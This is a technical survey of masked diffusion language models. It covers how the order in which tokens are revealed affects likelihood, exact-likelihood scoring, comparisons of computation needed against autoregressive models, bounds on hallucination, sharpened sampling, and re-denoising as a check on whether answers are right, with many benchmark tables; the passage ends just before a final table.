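A real denoiser learns each of these probabilities separately, and nothing in its design forces them to fit together. Suppose it has learned every probability in the example correctly except one: when x₂ is 1, it gives x₁ = 1 a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.818. The text 11 still has a probability of 0.45 from left to right, but from right to left it now has

0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385

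The table shows the probability of each text under four policies, all using this one denoiser.

| Policy | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Right to left | 0.385 | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.40 |
| Random order | 0.4175 | 0.05 | 0.1325 | 0.40 |
| Both at once | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

Each row adds up to one, so each is a proper distribution. The most probable text is 11 when generating left to right but 00 when generating right to left. Confidence decoding gives the second row because it fills the second position first, where the top token has a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.5 at the first position.

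In *Path-Dependent Denoising*, Kim (2026) measures the disagreement as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, here ln(0.45 / 0.385) = 0.156. Repeatedly swapping two neighbours in the order can turn any reveal order of a longer text into any other, and Kim proves that the log-ratio between the two orders is the sum of the log-ratios of those swaps. All orders give the text the same probability if and only if no such swap changes it.

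Kim also proves that a perfectly trained denoiser has no disagreement, even though language is written in one direction. The disagreement comes from limited capacity, imperfect training and masking patterns that training rarely covered. Once it exists, some orders work better than others. For any order that fills one token at a time, the average loss on real text is

entropy of the data + the sum of the denoiser's errors at each step of that order

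so the best order is the one that takes the denoiser through the contexts where its predictions are most accurate. If a complete beginning is easier to continue than a text with scattered gaps, that order is left to right. Kim's paper contains no experiments, so it explains how a preference for left to right could arise without showing that it does.

### A sum over reveal orders

For a text of any length, the probability under a policy is a sum over all the ways the policy could have produced it. Write S₁, S₂, … for the sets of positions that the program fills at each step, and "visible" for the tokens already filled before that step. Turok and colleagues write the chance of producing text x by one particular route as

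P(x, route) = Π over steps t of [ policy(S_t | visible) × Π over positions ℓ in S_t of p_θ(x^ℓ | visible) ]

The first factor is the chance that the policy selects those positions, and the second is the chance that the denoiser's probabilities then yield the right tokens. The probability of the text is the total over routes:

P_policy(x) = Σ over routes of P(x, route)

A three-token text has six possible routes if the program fills one token at a time, and 13 if it may fill several together. For a 20-token text, both counts exceed 10¹⁸, so summing over all the routes is infeasible.

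The ELBO averages the log-probability over random orders, so it is guaranteed to be a lower bound only for the random policy. In the two-token example, the bound for the sequence 11 is the average of ln 0.45 and ln 0.385, which corresponds to a probability of 0.416. That is just below the 0.4175 that the random policy gives, but above the 0.385 that confidence decoding gives, so it is not a lower bound for confidence decoding. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), every open diffusion model chooses positions by some measure of confidence, so the ELBO describes a sampler that hardly anyone uses.

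One remedy is to derive a separate bound for each policy. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) does this for learned policies. Its bound has a second term for the probability that the policy selects each position. Computing this term takes many extra runs, and the method omits it during training.

### How much a real model disagrees with itself

Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, measured the disagreement in LLaDA-2.1-mini, the smaller of the two LLaDA 2.1 models. The test used 1,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. Yao gave the model the first 32 tokens of each text and computed the probability of the next 128 by revealing the true tokens one at a time. The model works in blocks of 32 tokens, so only the order within each block could vary.

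A consistent model would give a text the same total log-probability for every order in which its tokens are revealed. The average log-likelihood was −3.00 nats per token from left to right (a nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms). The lowest result was −3.49, for an order that always revealed the token with the lowest probability under the model at that moment. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 20 and 33 for the same network on the same texts. Over 128 tokens, the difference of 0.49 nats per token adds up to about 63 nats, a factor of roughly 10²⁷ in the probability of the passage.

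No program could generate text in the worst of these orders, because choosing the next position requires knowing the hidden tokens. The result still proves that the model is inconsistent, since by the chain rule a consistent model would give the same total even for that order. But 0.49 nats is the difference between the extremes of the test, and common policies differ by less. When Yao let the model write its own continuations, confidence decoding filled in the words in nearly the same order as left-to-right writing (the rank correlation was 0.89 in the first block, where 1 means the orders are identical).

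### Even and uneven confidence

Two routes with the same total probability can spread it differently over the steps. One might have a moderate probability at every step, while another has a probability near 1 at most steps and a very low one at a single step. By Yao's uniform-spreading theorem, the even route is more likely to reproduce a given target text when the program always picks the most probable token.

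Let q_t be the probability of the target token at step t, and suppose that the product of all n of these values is fixed at P. Yao models each step as a contest in which a single rival token has all the remaining probability, 1 − q, and a little random noise disturbs the log-probability of each. The chance that the target wins is

f(q) = Φ( (ln q − ln(1 − q)) / (s√2) )

where s is the size of the noise and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. The chance of recovering the whole text is the product of the f(q_t). If the noise is not too large (up to about s = 1.05), this product is highest when every q_t equals P^(1/n).

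For example, take a two-token text with P = 0.36 and s = 0.5. If both steps have a probability of 0.6, each succeeds 72% of the time and the program recovers the text 51% of the time. If the steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the first almost always succeeds but the second succeeds only 28% of the time, so the program recovers the text about 28% of the time. At the second step, the program usually chooses the other token, which has a probability of 0.6, and the first step's higher probability can't make up for that. When the probabilities are only slightly uneven, the loss grows in proportion to the variance of log q, so Yao proposes reporting that variance alongside the average confidence.

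The theorem does not show that the model's answers are correct. It holds the total probability fixed, whereas the C4 test showed that the total changes with the order. It also models noise that a program taking the top token does not have. If the target text is wrong, evenly spread confidence would only make the model more likely to reproduce the mistake.

Yao therefore tested the link to correctness directly, using the same model's 94,852 answers to questions from four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average variance of log q in brackets.

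| Benchmark | Left to right | Highest confidence | Largest margin | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues) | 79.7 (0.138) | 78.8 (0.090) | 78.4 (0.101) | 75.8 (0.571) |
| CMath (Chinese primary-school arithmetic) | 91.7 (0.067) | 90.3 (0.042) | 90.9 (0.045) | 69.2 (0.354) |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-way questions on many subjects) | 54.8 (0.110) | 53.1 (0.081) | 52.0 (0.100) | 19.6 (0.573) |
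| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.1 (0.289) | 75.1 (0.216) | 71.9 (0.255) | 67.3 (0.797) |

Random order had by far the highest variance and the lowest accuracy on every benchmark. Among the other three policies, lower variance did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Confidence decoding always had the lowest variance, but writing from left to right was more accurate on three of the four benchmarks.

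Comparing individual answers is more informative. Correct answers had a lower average variance than wrong ones in all 16 combinations of benchmark and policy. On CMath with confidence decoding, for example, the average was 0.039 for correct answers and 0.068 for wrong ones. The link was usually weak, with rank correlations between −0.06 and −0.39, and in two of the 16 cases the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Question difficulty may also explain some of the link, since a hard question can cause both uneven confidence and a wrong answer.

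Variance did provide some information beyond average confidence. Yao split each benchmark's answers at the median of each measure. On CMath, answers with low average confidence and low variance were right 94.1% of the time, against 89.6% for those with high average confidence and high variance. Yao concludes that low variance was never worse at similar average confidence, but the paper's IFEval results include an exception. Among the less confident answers on that benchmark, those with high variance were right 67.3% of the time and those with low variance 64.7%.

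Variance was not useful for choosing between answers. When Yao took the lowest-variance answer among the four policies for each question, accuracy was slightly lower on every benchmark than when using the best single policy throughout. For all of these results, the graders checked final answers and whether the output followed its instructions, but not the reasoning steps.

### The exact likelihood of a fixed rule

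The sum over routes becomes easy when the policy involves no chance. A rule such as "fill the most confident blank" always selects the same positions for the same visible tokens, so every route but one has a probability of zero. Turok and colleagues use this to compute the exact likelihood, in a method they call DUEL (Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood). The program repeats the generation loop on a text that already exists, and reveals the true token at each chosen position instead of drawing one:

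```
hidden = all positions of the text
total  = 0
while hidden is not empty:
    probs  = denoiser(prompt, tokens revealed so far)   # one run
    chosen = policy(probs, hidden)                      # same rule as in generation
    for each position i in chosen:
        total = total + log(probs[i][true token at i])
        reveal the true token at i
    remove chosen from hidden
```

For the text 11 in the two-token example, confidence decoding starts with the second position, where the true token has a probability of 0.55. With that token visible, the first position's true token has a probability of 0.7. The log-probability of the text is ln 0.55 + ln 0.7 = ln 0.385, which matches the table. The method needs no retraining and works for any deterministic decoding rule, including rules that fill several positions at once.

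The rule for choosing which position to reveal next must not use the hidden tokens. For iLLaDA, Nie and colleagues score multiple-choice answers by a similar replay, but at each step they reveal the position whose true token has the highest probability. A generator can't do that because it doesn't have access to the true tokens. The scores are therefore not the probabilities of any sampler, as Nie and colleagues note. Choosing answers by these scores was still more accurate than choosing by the likelihood bound, by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points on three benchmarks.

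### The likelihood gap to autoregressive models

Exact likelihoods allow a fairer comparison with autoregressive models, whose likelihoods are also exact. Turok and colleagues compared small models of 110 million parameters with the same training data and computation. They scored the masked model MDLM with confidence decoding inside blocks of four tokens. The table shows the perplexities.

| Test text | Autoregressive | MDLM, bound | MDLM, exact |
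|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, as in training | 17.5 | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| Wikipedia | 25.3 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| News | 52.1 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| Lambada (passages from novels) | 52.1 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Medical papers | 48.6 | 43.6 | 42.0 |

On the web pages, the exact figure removes about a fifth of the gap. The masked model was already ahead on novels and medical papers, two kinds of text that were not in its training data. Lambada was the only one of 21 such tests where the exact perplexity was higher than the perplexity from the bound, which is possible only because the two figures are for different policies. With blocks of four, confidence decoding can depart only slightly from left-to-right order, so these results are weak evidence about a model that chooses freely among 32 or 256 positions.

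At 8 billion parameters, LLaDA's exact perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.5, compared with 7.9 for Llama 3. Llama 3 was trained on different data, and several times as much of it, so the difference is not due to diffusion alone.

#### From 16 times the computation to 9

The comparison that put the training computation of masked models at 16 times that of autoregressive models used the bound for the masked models and the exact value for the autoregressive ones. Turok and colleagues repeated it on the original models, which ranged from 19 million to about a billion parameters and were trained with five amounts of computation. For each amount, they fitted a curve of loss against model size and took its lowest point. The table gives the loss, in nats per token, for three of these amounts, in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

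| Training budget | Autoregressive loss | Masked, bound | Masked, exact | Gap, bound | Gap, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.918 | 3.449 | 3.398 | 14.6× | 10.0× |
| 30 | 2.620 | 3.110 | 3.044 | 15.3× | 9.6× |
| 100 | 2.436 | 2.897 | 2.825 | 15.9× | 9.4× |

At the largest budget, the exact loss is only 0.072 nats lower than the bound, yet the gap shrinks from 15.9 to 9.4 times. This happens because loss falls very slowly with computation. For the masked models it is proportional to (computation)^(−0.066), so doubling the budget lowers the loss by only about 4.5%. To bring 2.825 down to 2.436, the budget has to grow by a factor of

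(2.825 / 2.436)^(1/0.066) ≈ 9.4

Small errors in measuring the loss therefore turn into large errors in the gap.

Turok and colleagues scored the masked models from left to right, one token per step, because this order is closest to autoregressive generation. The gap of 9.4 therefore applies to masked models that do not generate tokens in parallel. It would be larger with several tokens per step.

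The study also replaces a bound with an exact value and, at the same time, replaces random order with left-to-right order. Yao found that left-to-right order gave the highest likelihood of the orders tested on LLaDA-2.1-mini. The improvement is therefore partly a correction of the measurement and partly the benefit of a better order, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

The study doesn't explain the remaining factor of about nine. Hong and colleagues found that masked models waste training effort on texts with too many or too few visible tokens, which may account for part of it. The largest budget, 10²⁰ operations, is tiny compared with those of today's large models, and Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a discrete diffusion model on the scale of the leading autoregressive ones.

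### Picking the most probable answer

Turok and colleagues also tested LLaDA on six multiple-choice benchmarks whose options average about 18 tokens or more, taking the option with the highest likelihood as its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Bound | Exact, highest confidence | Exact, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT reading comprehension | 20 | 55.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
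| LSAT logical reasoning | 20 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 25 | 34.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| MuTual (dialogue) | 25 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Average | | 54.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 |

The exact likelihood did better on every benchmark, by up to 9.7 points on reading comprehension (the LSAT is the American law school admission test). All three columns use the same network, so some of its apparent mistakes came from the scoring method. The bound did worse partly because it can only be estimated from random maskings. With a single masking per option, three of the six results were no better than guessing, and with the usual 128, accuracy was still rising slowly on most benchmarks. The exact method needed only 18 to 29 runs per option.

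Scoring left to right instead of with the bound also made the likelihood a better guide to when the model was right. AUROC, the chance that the model is more confident on a randomly chosen question it gets right than on one it gets wrong, rose from 0.60 to 0.64. This is still weak, since guessing gives 0.5.

On the two logical reasoning benchmarks, the most probable option was wrong more than half the time, even with the best scoring method. The model still did far better than chance, so its probabilities favour correct conclusions to some degree. But it only picks a conclusion from a short list and writes no reasoning to check.

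### Comparing unmasking policies

Because each policy has its own exact likelihood, the method can also compare policies. Turok and colleagues measured perplexity under three of them, using a small block diffusion model with 16-token blocks and 1,000 held-out web texts of 1,024 tokens each.

| Policy | 1 token per step | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 21.5 | 44.5 | 109.0 | 240.3 |
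| Highest confidence | 22.0 | 34.7 | 67.2 | 165.5 |
| Largest margin | 22.4 | 32.3 | 57.7 | 141.3 |

With one token per step, the three policies perform almost equally, with left to right slightly ahead. Left to right becomes the worst as soon as the program fills several tokens at once, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other most. The likelihood bound for this model is 23.5 regardless of policy or speed, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

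The rise in perplexity from left to right across the table is real. A program that fills eight tokens per step samples from a much worse distribution than one that fills them one at a time. A policy built for parallel generation can do better than these three, but the likelihood still depends on the policy as well as the network.

Turok and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5, an autoregressive model, to compare texts that the policies had generated with the small model and LLaDA, without telling it which policy had produced which. The comparisons gave a clear winner for 14 pairs of policies. The winner also scored better on exact perplexity in all 14 pairs, on MAUVE in 12 and on generative perplexity in only eight. In one pair of texts, a left-to-right text that had collapsed into hundreds of repetitions of "I" had a generative perplexity of 4.8, while a garbled but recognisable news report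 had one of 336. Exact perplexity measures how well the sampler's distribution covers real text, so repetition doesn't improve it.

The judge rated fluency, grammar, coherence and consistency but did not check facts, so the result measures only how well a sampler imitates human text.

### Samplers without an exact likelihood

DUEL does not cover policies that choose positions at random, because many routes then contribute to the probability of a text. It also excludes remasking, because a sampler that can mask a token again can reach the same text by an unlimited number of routes. DiffusionGemma's sampler has the same problem, since it replaces unaccepted tokens with random ones at every step.

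The method also assumes that the program draws each token from the denoiser's full probabilities. Runs that always take the top token put all the probability on a single text per prompt. In the two-token example, confidence decoding with top tokens writes 11, because it takes 1 at the second position (0.55) and then 1 at the first (0.7). But when tokens are sampled under the same policy, the most probable text is 00, at 0.40 against 0.385 for 11. A benchmark score from a top-token run is therefore a score for the text that the run produced, which may not be the most probable one.

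## Why probable text need not be valid reasoning

A diffusion model is trained to match how often different texts appear in its data, so it favours valid reasoning only where valid solutions are more common than invalid ones or easier to predict. Valid solutions may be easier to predict because a network that has learned to multiply can use that skill in thousands of worked solutions, whereas it has to learn most mistakes separately. But the model can also learn to favour a mistake that many people make, because that mistake is common and easy to predict.

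### The most probable text and the most probable answer

Suppose a model answers the problem about Ben's marbles. It can write a correct solution in twelve wordings, each with a probability of 0.05, for a total of 0.60. One wrong solution, a common mistake that is nearly always worded the same way, has a probability of 0.10. The remaining 0.30 is spread over thirty other wrong texts with a probability of 0.01 each.

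The most probable text is wrong, so a program that searched for it would be wrong every time. But a randomly drawn text is right 60% of the time. In 25 draws, the right answer would turn up about 15 times and the stock mistake two or three times, so a majority vote would almost always be right.

The most probable text can be wrong even when most of the total probability lies on correct texts, because the model assigns probability to each wording and a correct solution can usually be worded in many ways. The most probable text can also be correct when most of the total probability lies on wrong texts. A run that always picks the most probable token need not produce the most probable answer either.

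### A lower bound on errors

In the example, 40% of the model's probability is on wrong texts. Training on cleaner data would help, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors can be unavoidable even if the training data contain none. They use the model as a classifier that tells valid texts from invalid ones, and show that if it classifies badly, it must also generate badly.

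Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The training texts come from a distribution p that gives E no probability. The model's own distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. The classification test draws half its texts from p and half uniformly from E. The classifier calls a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of texts it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then

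err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p and p̂ give to the texts above the threshold.

The proof takes a few lines. Twice err_iiv equals the share of E above the threshold plus the probability under p of the valid texts below it.

1. Every wrong text above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|. The share of E that these texts make up is therefore no larger than the probability the model gives them.
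2. The probability of the texts below the threshold differs between p and p̂ by δ.
3. Under p̂, the valid texts below the threshold have at most 1/|E| each, so at most |V|/|E| together. The rest of the probability there belongs to wrong texts.

Adding these up, 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the inequality.

For example, suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the training data never mention. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects the right date along with all the others, so err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365.

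The result assumes that the training data contain no errors, that wrong texts greatly outnumber valid ones, and that δ is small. Real training data do contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to make the model err more. The second assumption seems safe for long solutions, which can go wrong in many ways. The third is the most important. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the ordinary training loss when the probabilities above the threshold are all scaled up or down together. If δ were large, such a rescaling would lower the loss, so training should keep δ small. Reinforcement learning uses a different objective and can make δ large. The bound also doesn't force errors on a model that answers every question with "I don't know", which is why the paper calls errors inevitable only for base models.

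The proof treats the model only as a distribution over complete texts, however they are generated, so the inequality also holds for a masked diffusion model under any unmasking policy. There is less reason to expect a small δ for such a model, though. Masked diffusion training lowers a bound for the random unmasking policy, so it does not push δ towards zero for confidence decoding or for filling several positions at once. When δ is large, the inequality constrains the error rate only weakly, and the rate may still be high for other reasons, such as parallel prediction.

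How much the bound matters for reasoning depends on err_iiv. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one in training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier bound for such arbitrary facts. Under the newer bound, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Arithmetic does follow a pattern, and the bound can fall to zero for a network that has learned it. The bound stays above zero if the network is too weak to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only the previous two words to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in the same two words, so the model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow and is wrong at least half the time.

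### When correct answers gather probability

The bound limits the total probability of wrong texts from below but does not say how that probability is spread. If mistakes are varied and correct solutions agree on the answer, the right answer can collect more probability than any wrong one, as it does in the marble example. Sharpening tries to exploit this. It raises the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here is what it does to the marble example:

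| α | Twelve correct wordings | Stock mistake | Thirty other wrong texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 4 | 43% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 4% | 96% | under 0.1% |

Mild sharpening helps because it removes the scattered errors, but strong sharpening puts nearly all the probability on the most probable text, which here is the common mistake.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this on autoregressive models. Their method, power sampling, sharpens the probabilities of complete texts, whereas the usual practice of lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token probability separately. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives "a" a weight of 0.44² = 0.19 as the first token and "b" a weight of 0.56² = 0.31, so "b" is more likely.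 Power sampling gives "a" the same weight but "b" only 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16, so "a" is more likely, because the most probable complete text starts with it.

Computing these sums for real texts is infeasible, so Karan and Du's program samples by trial and error. It writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after that position and compares the two versions. It always accepts a rewrite that is sufficiently more probable, and sometimes accepts one that is less probable. The program extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites per block. On MATH-500 this took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster.

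The table gives the percentage of final answers that are correct, or of programs that pass their tests. The last column gives results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
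| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

This is good evidence that a model's more probable solutions are right more often than its average ones. However, most of the gain came from low temperature, which accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The best setting was α = 4, and Karan and Du note that maximising likelihood outright is not necessarily best for reasoning. *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) also suggests this. Its sampler scored 81.8% on MATH-500, 7 points more than power sampling, while its solutions covered a wider range of likelihoods than those of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

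#### Where sharpening stops helping

The gains shrink on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated power sampling with α = 4 on three models. It scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher on MATH-500 than ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature, but did worse in three of four comparisons on AIME problems. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is predictable, so a sampler that favors probable text will tend to produce loops.

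Another of their experiments tested whether better reasoning is just more probable text. They ran a base model alongside a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model got 10.0% right, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Using the base model's own top token at those positions, after the trained model's usual opening word, gave only 14.7%. Some of the choices that lead to right answers on hard problems are therefore less probable under the base model than its own top token.

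Sharpening can also make a majority vote less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, took votes over eight solutions, drawn either normally or with α = 4. Sharpening lowered the vote's accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. They explain this with an example much like the marble one, with several moderately probable correct solutions and a single strong wrong one. The effect begins at α = 2 in the marble table, where the right answer's probability rises from 60% to 70% but its lead over the stock mistake shrinks from 50 points to 47.

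The same α also affects some problems much more than others. With α = 4, a solution three times as probable as another becomes 81 times as probable, while one 100 times as probable becomes 100 million times as probable. An α that has a mild effect on one problem can therefore reduce another to a single solution.

### Sharpened sampling from diffusion models

Power sampling does have counterparts for diffusion models, but they are approximate. Karan and Du's program needs the probability of each complete draft, which is usually infeasible to compute for a diffusion model. (Turok and colleagues' exact likelihood would supply it for a deterministic rule, but neither of the methods below uses it.)

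Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, work one token at a time instead. To sample from the sharpened distribution, a program should choose token v for a blank with a weight of

P(v | visible)^α × Σ over completions of P(completion | visible, v)^α

The first factor is ordinary temperature. The second favours tokens that allow a very probable completion of the text. Summing over all completions is infeasible, so Fang and colleagues treat the remaining blanks as independent. This approximation takes one extra run of the network per candidate token.

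With LLaDA on MATH-500, the new sampler got 36.0% of final answers right, compared with 34.9% for confidence decoding and 25.1% for random order. The larger benefit was variety, since in 16 attempts the new sampler solved 70.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 46.5% for confidence decoding. In a test with another diffusion model, WeDLM, the sampler accepted more than 97% of the tokens that ordinary temperature sampling proposed. The look-ahead term therefore had little influence, which makes this a weak test of sharpening whole texts.

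Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors*, generate several texts in parallel with sharpened token probabilities. Their method keeps a weight for each text that corrects for the difference between sharpening the probabilities of individual tokens and sharpening those of whole texts. During generation, it duplicates texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. The table shows the percentage of programs generated with LLaDA that passed their tests.

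| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| Top token at each step | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Sharpened tokens, no weights | 30.5 | 29.2 |
| Sharpened tokens, with weights | 33.8 | 31.0 |

As with autoregressive models, most of the gain comes from sharpening each token, and sharpening whole texts adds only a few points. These tests measure whether programs work and answers are right, so they don't show whether the more probable solutions were also better reasoned.

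Varied samples are useful only if there is a good way to choose among them. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* reports that making the reveal order more random helps diffusion models find a right answer in at least one of many attempts, but that the added variety can make a majority vote less accurate. Using a separate model to score the answers recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Learning a rule or its local traces

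A model could learn which phrases usually surround a conclusion without learning what makes the conclusion follow. This is difficult to test with ordinary text, because it is hard to check every output for validity or to tell whether the model has memorised it. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) therefore uses an artificial rule called parity. Each grid in the data had 36 black or white cells, divided into groups of equal size, and every group had to contain an even number of black cells.

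Predicting whether one cell in a group of nine is black requires counting the black cells among all eight others. For any smaller set of cells, every pattern is equally common, so no local regularity can substitute for the parity rule. A model that ignores the rule also loses very little likelihood. If all 36 cells form one group, it loses only one bit of log-likelihood per grid, although half of the grids it generates are invalid.

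Wang and colleagues trained diffusion models with Gaussian noise on 4,096 such grids. The models followed the rule almost perfectly for groups of up to four cells and unreliably for groups of six. None of them, including the largest network with 12 layers, learned it for groups of nine or more within a million training steps. Most of the valid groups the models produced at those sizes were copies from the training data. The valid grids that were new usually combined memorised groups in new ways.

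Timing explains part of this. The models needed roughly 1,000 steps to learn the rule for pairs, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They began to reproduce whole training grids after several hundred thousand steps, whatever the group size, so for larger groups memorisation came first. More training grids delayed memorisation almost in proportion. With 4,096 or more, a model could learn the rule for groups of six, but with 2,048 it memorised the grids first.

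Autoregressive models of matching size showed the same pattern and went through both stages faster, so the difficulty isn't specific to diffusion. It also depends on more than how many cells a rule covers. The diffusion models learned "exactly K of the 36 cells are black" about as quickly as parity for pairs. A model that is off by three can approach the right count one cell at a time, whereas parity gives no sign of partial progress. On 6×6 Sudoku grids, which combine several such rules, the models produced many valid new grids but stayed further from perfect accuracy.

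*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about rules for exact quantities. It analyses a two-layer diffusion model trained on images in which the lengths of two patches, treated as vectors, must add up to one. The model follows this rule with a constant error.

Both studies used small networks with Gaussian noise, and neither tested a masked language model. Written reasoning may also make such rules easier to learn, because it can break a long rule into short ones. To check the parity of 36 cells, a model could write a running tally of "odd" and "even", in which each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new cell. Wang and colleagues' models learned rules of that size quickly, but the whole tally is valid only if every entry is valid.

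## Whether valid reasoning is more stable under denoising

If a model has learned what makes one step follow from another, the rest of a valid solution should help it recover any part that is hidden. For example, if the first 18 in "3 × 6 = 18, and 18 − 9 = 9" is hidden, the text on both sides of the blank implies 18. In an invalid solution, the surrounding steps don't all support the original text, so a denoiser should often fill the blank with something else.

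Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Manifold*, extended this idea to the whole distribution that a diffusion model learns. Their "manifold" is the small region of possible texts where the model puts most of its probability. They hypothesized that valid solutions are stable attractors on the manifold (states that a process returns to after a disturbance), while invalid ones lie off it and drift when disturbed. If so, a program could check reasoning without an answer key by disturbing a solution and testing whether it returns.

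### Hiding an answer and restoring it

Ruan and colleagues call their score Bidirectional Manifold Consistency (BMC). It works like this:

1. The model answers a question in the usual way, for example in 1,024 denoising steps.
2. A program hides each token of the finished answer with a probability of 0.9.
3. The same model fills the blanks again, in only 16 steps.
4. The program compares the restored answer with the original.
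5. It does this four times in all and combines the results.

Four restorations take 64 steps, about 6% of the cost of the answer itself.

The score in step 4 is a weighted sum of six measures: the share of hidden tokens restored exactly, the similarity in meaning (according to a separate small network), the share of the original's numbers that reappear, whether the final answer is the same, the letter-by-letter similarity, and the model's average confidence while restoring. A single measure could easily mislead. For example, "The answer is 81 dollars" and "The answer is 18 dollars" are very close in meaning and spelling and differ only in the number, while replacing "compute" with "calculate" fails the exact-token test although nothing is wrong.

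### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Ruan and colleagues tested how well BMC separates right final answers from wrong ones. They compared it with the model's average token confidence, with self-consistency (the share of ten separate answers that agree with the majority) and with the model's rating of its own answer. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

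| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, confidence | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.550 | 0.482 |
| LLaDA, own rating | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.529 |
| LLaDA, self-consistency | 0.872 | 0.803 | 0.735 | 0.539 |
| LLaDA, BMC | 0.893 | 0.820 | 0.777 | 0.678 |
| Dream, confidence | 0.641 | 0.522 | 0.463 | 0.468 |
| Dream, own rating | 0.565 | 0.525 | 0.570 | 0.539 |
| Dream, self-consistency | 0.684 | 0.675 | 0.708 | 0.527 |
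| Dream, BMC | 0.898 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.605 |

BMC is ahead in every comparison, and it needs only one answer, compared with ten for self-consistency. But for LLaDA on the two mathematics sets it leads by only about two points, and that lead depends on how its six parts are weighted. In a separate test on GSM8K, BMC had an AUROC of 0.880 with weights tuned to the task and 0.821 with equal weights, which would have put it behind self-consistency. The method needs no training, but tuning the weights normally requires some answers already known to be right or wrong.

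The GPQA result is odd because LLaDA got 24.8% of the questions right, about what guessing among four options would give. Most of its right answers were probably luck, so it isn't clear what BMC was detecting.

#### Trying again when the score is low

The program can also use the BMC score to decide whether to retry. It accepts an answer that scores above 0.75 and otherwise generates another, up to ten times. If none passes, it returns the one with the highest score. Ruan and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold using held-out GSM8K problems, where correct answers averaged about 0.85 and wrong ones about 0.60. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for LLaDA.

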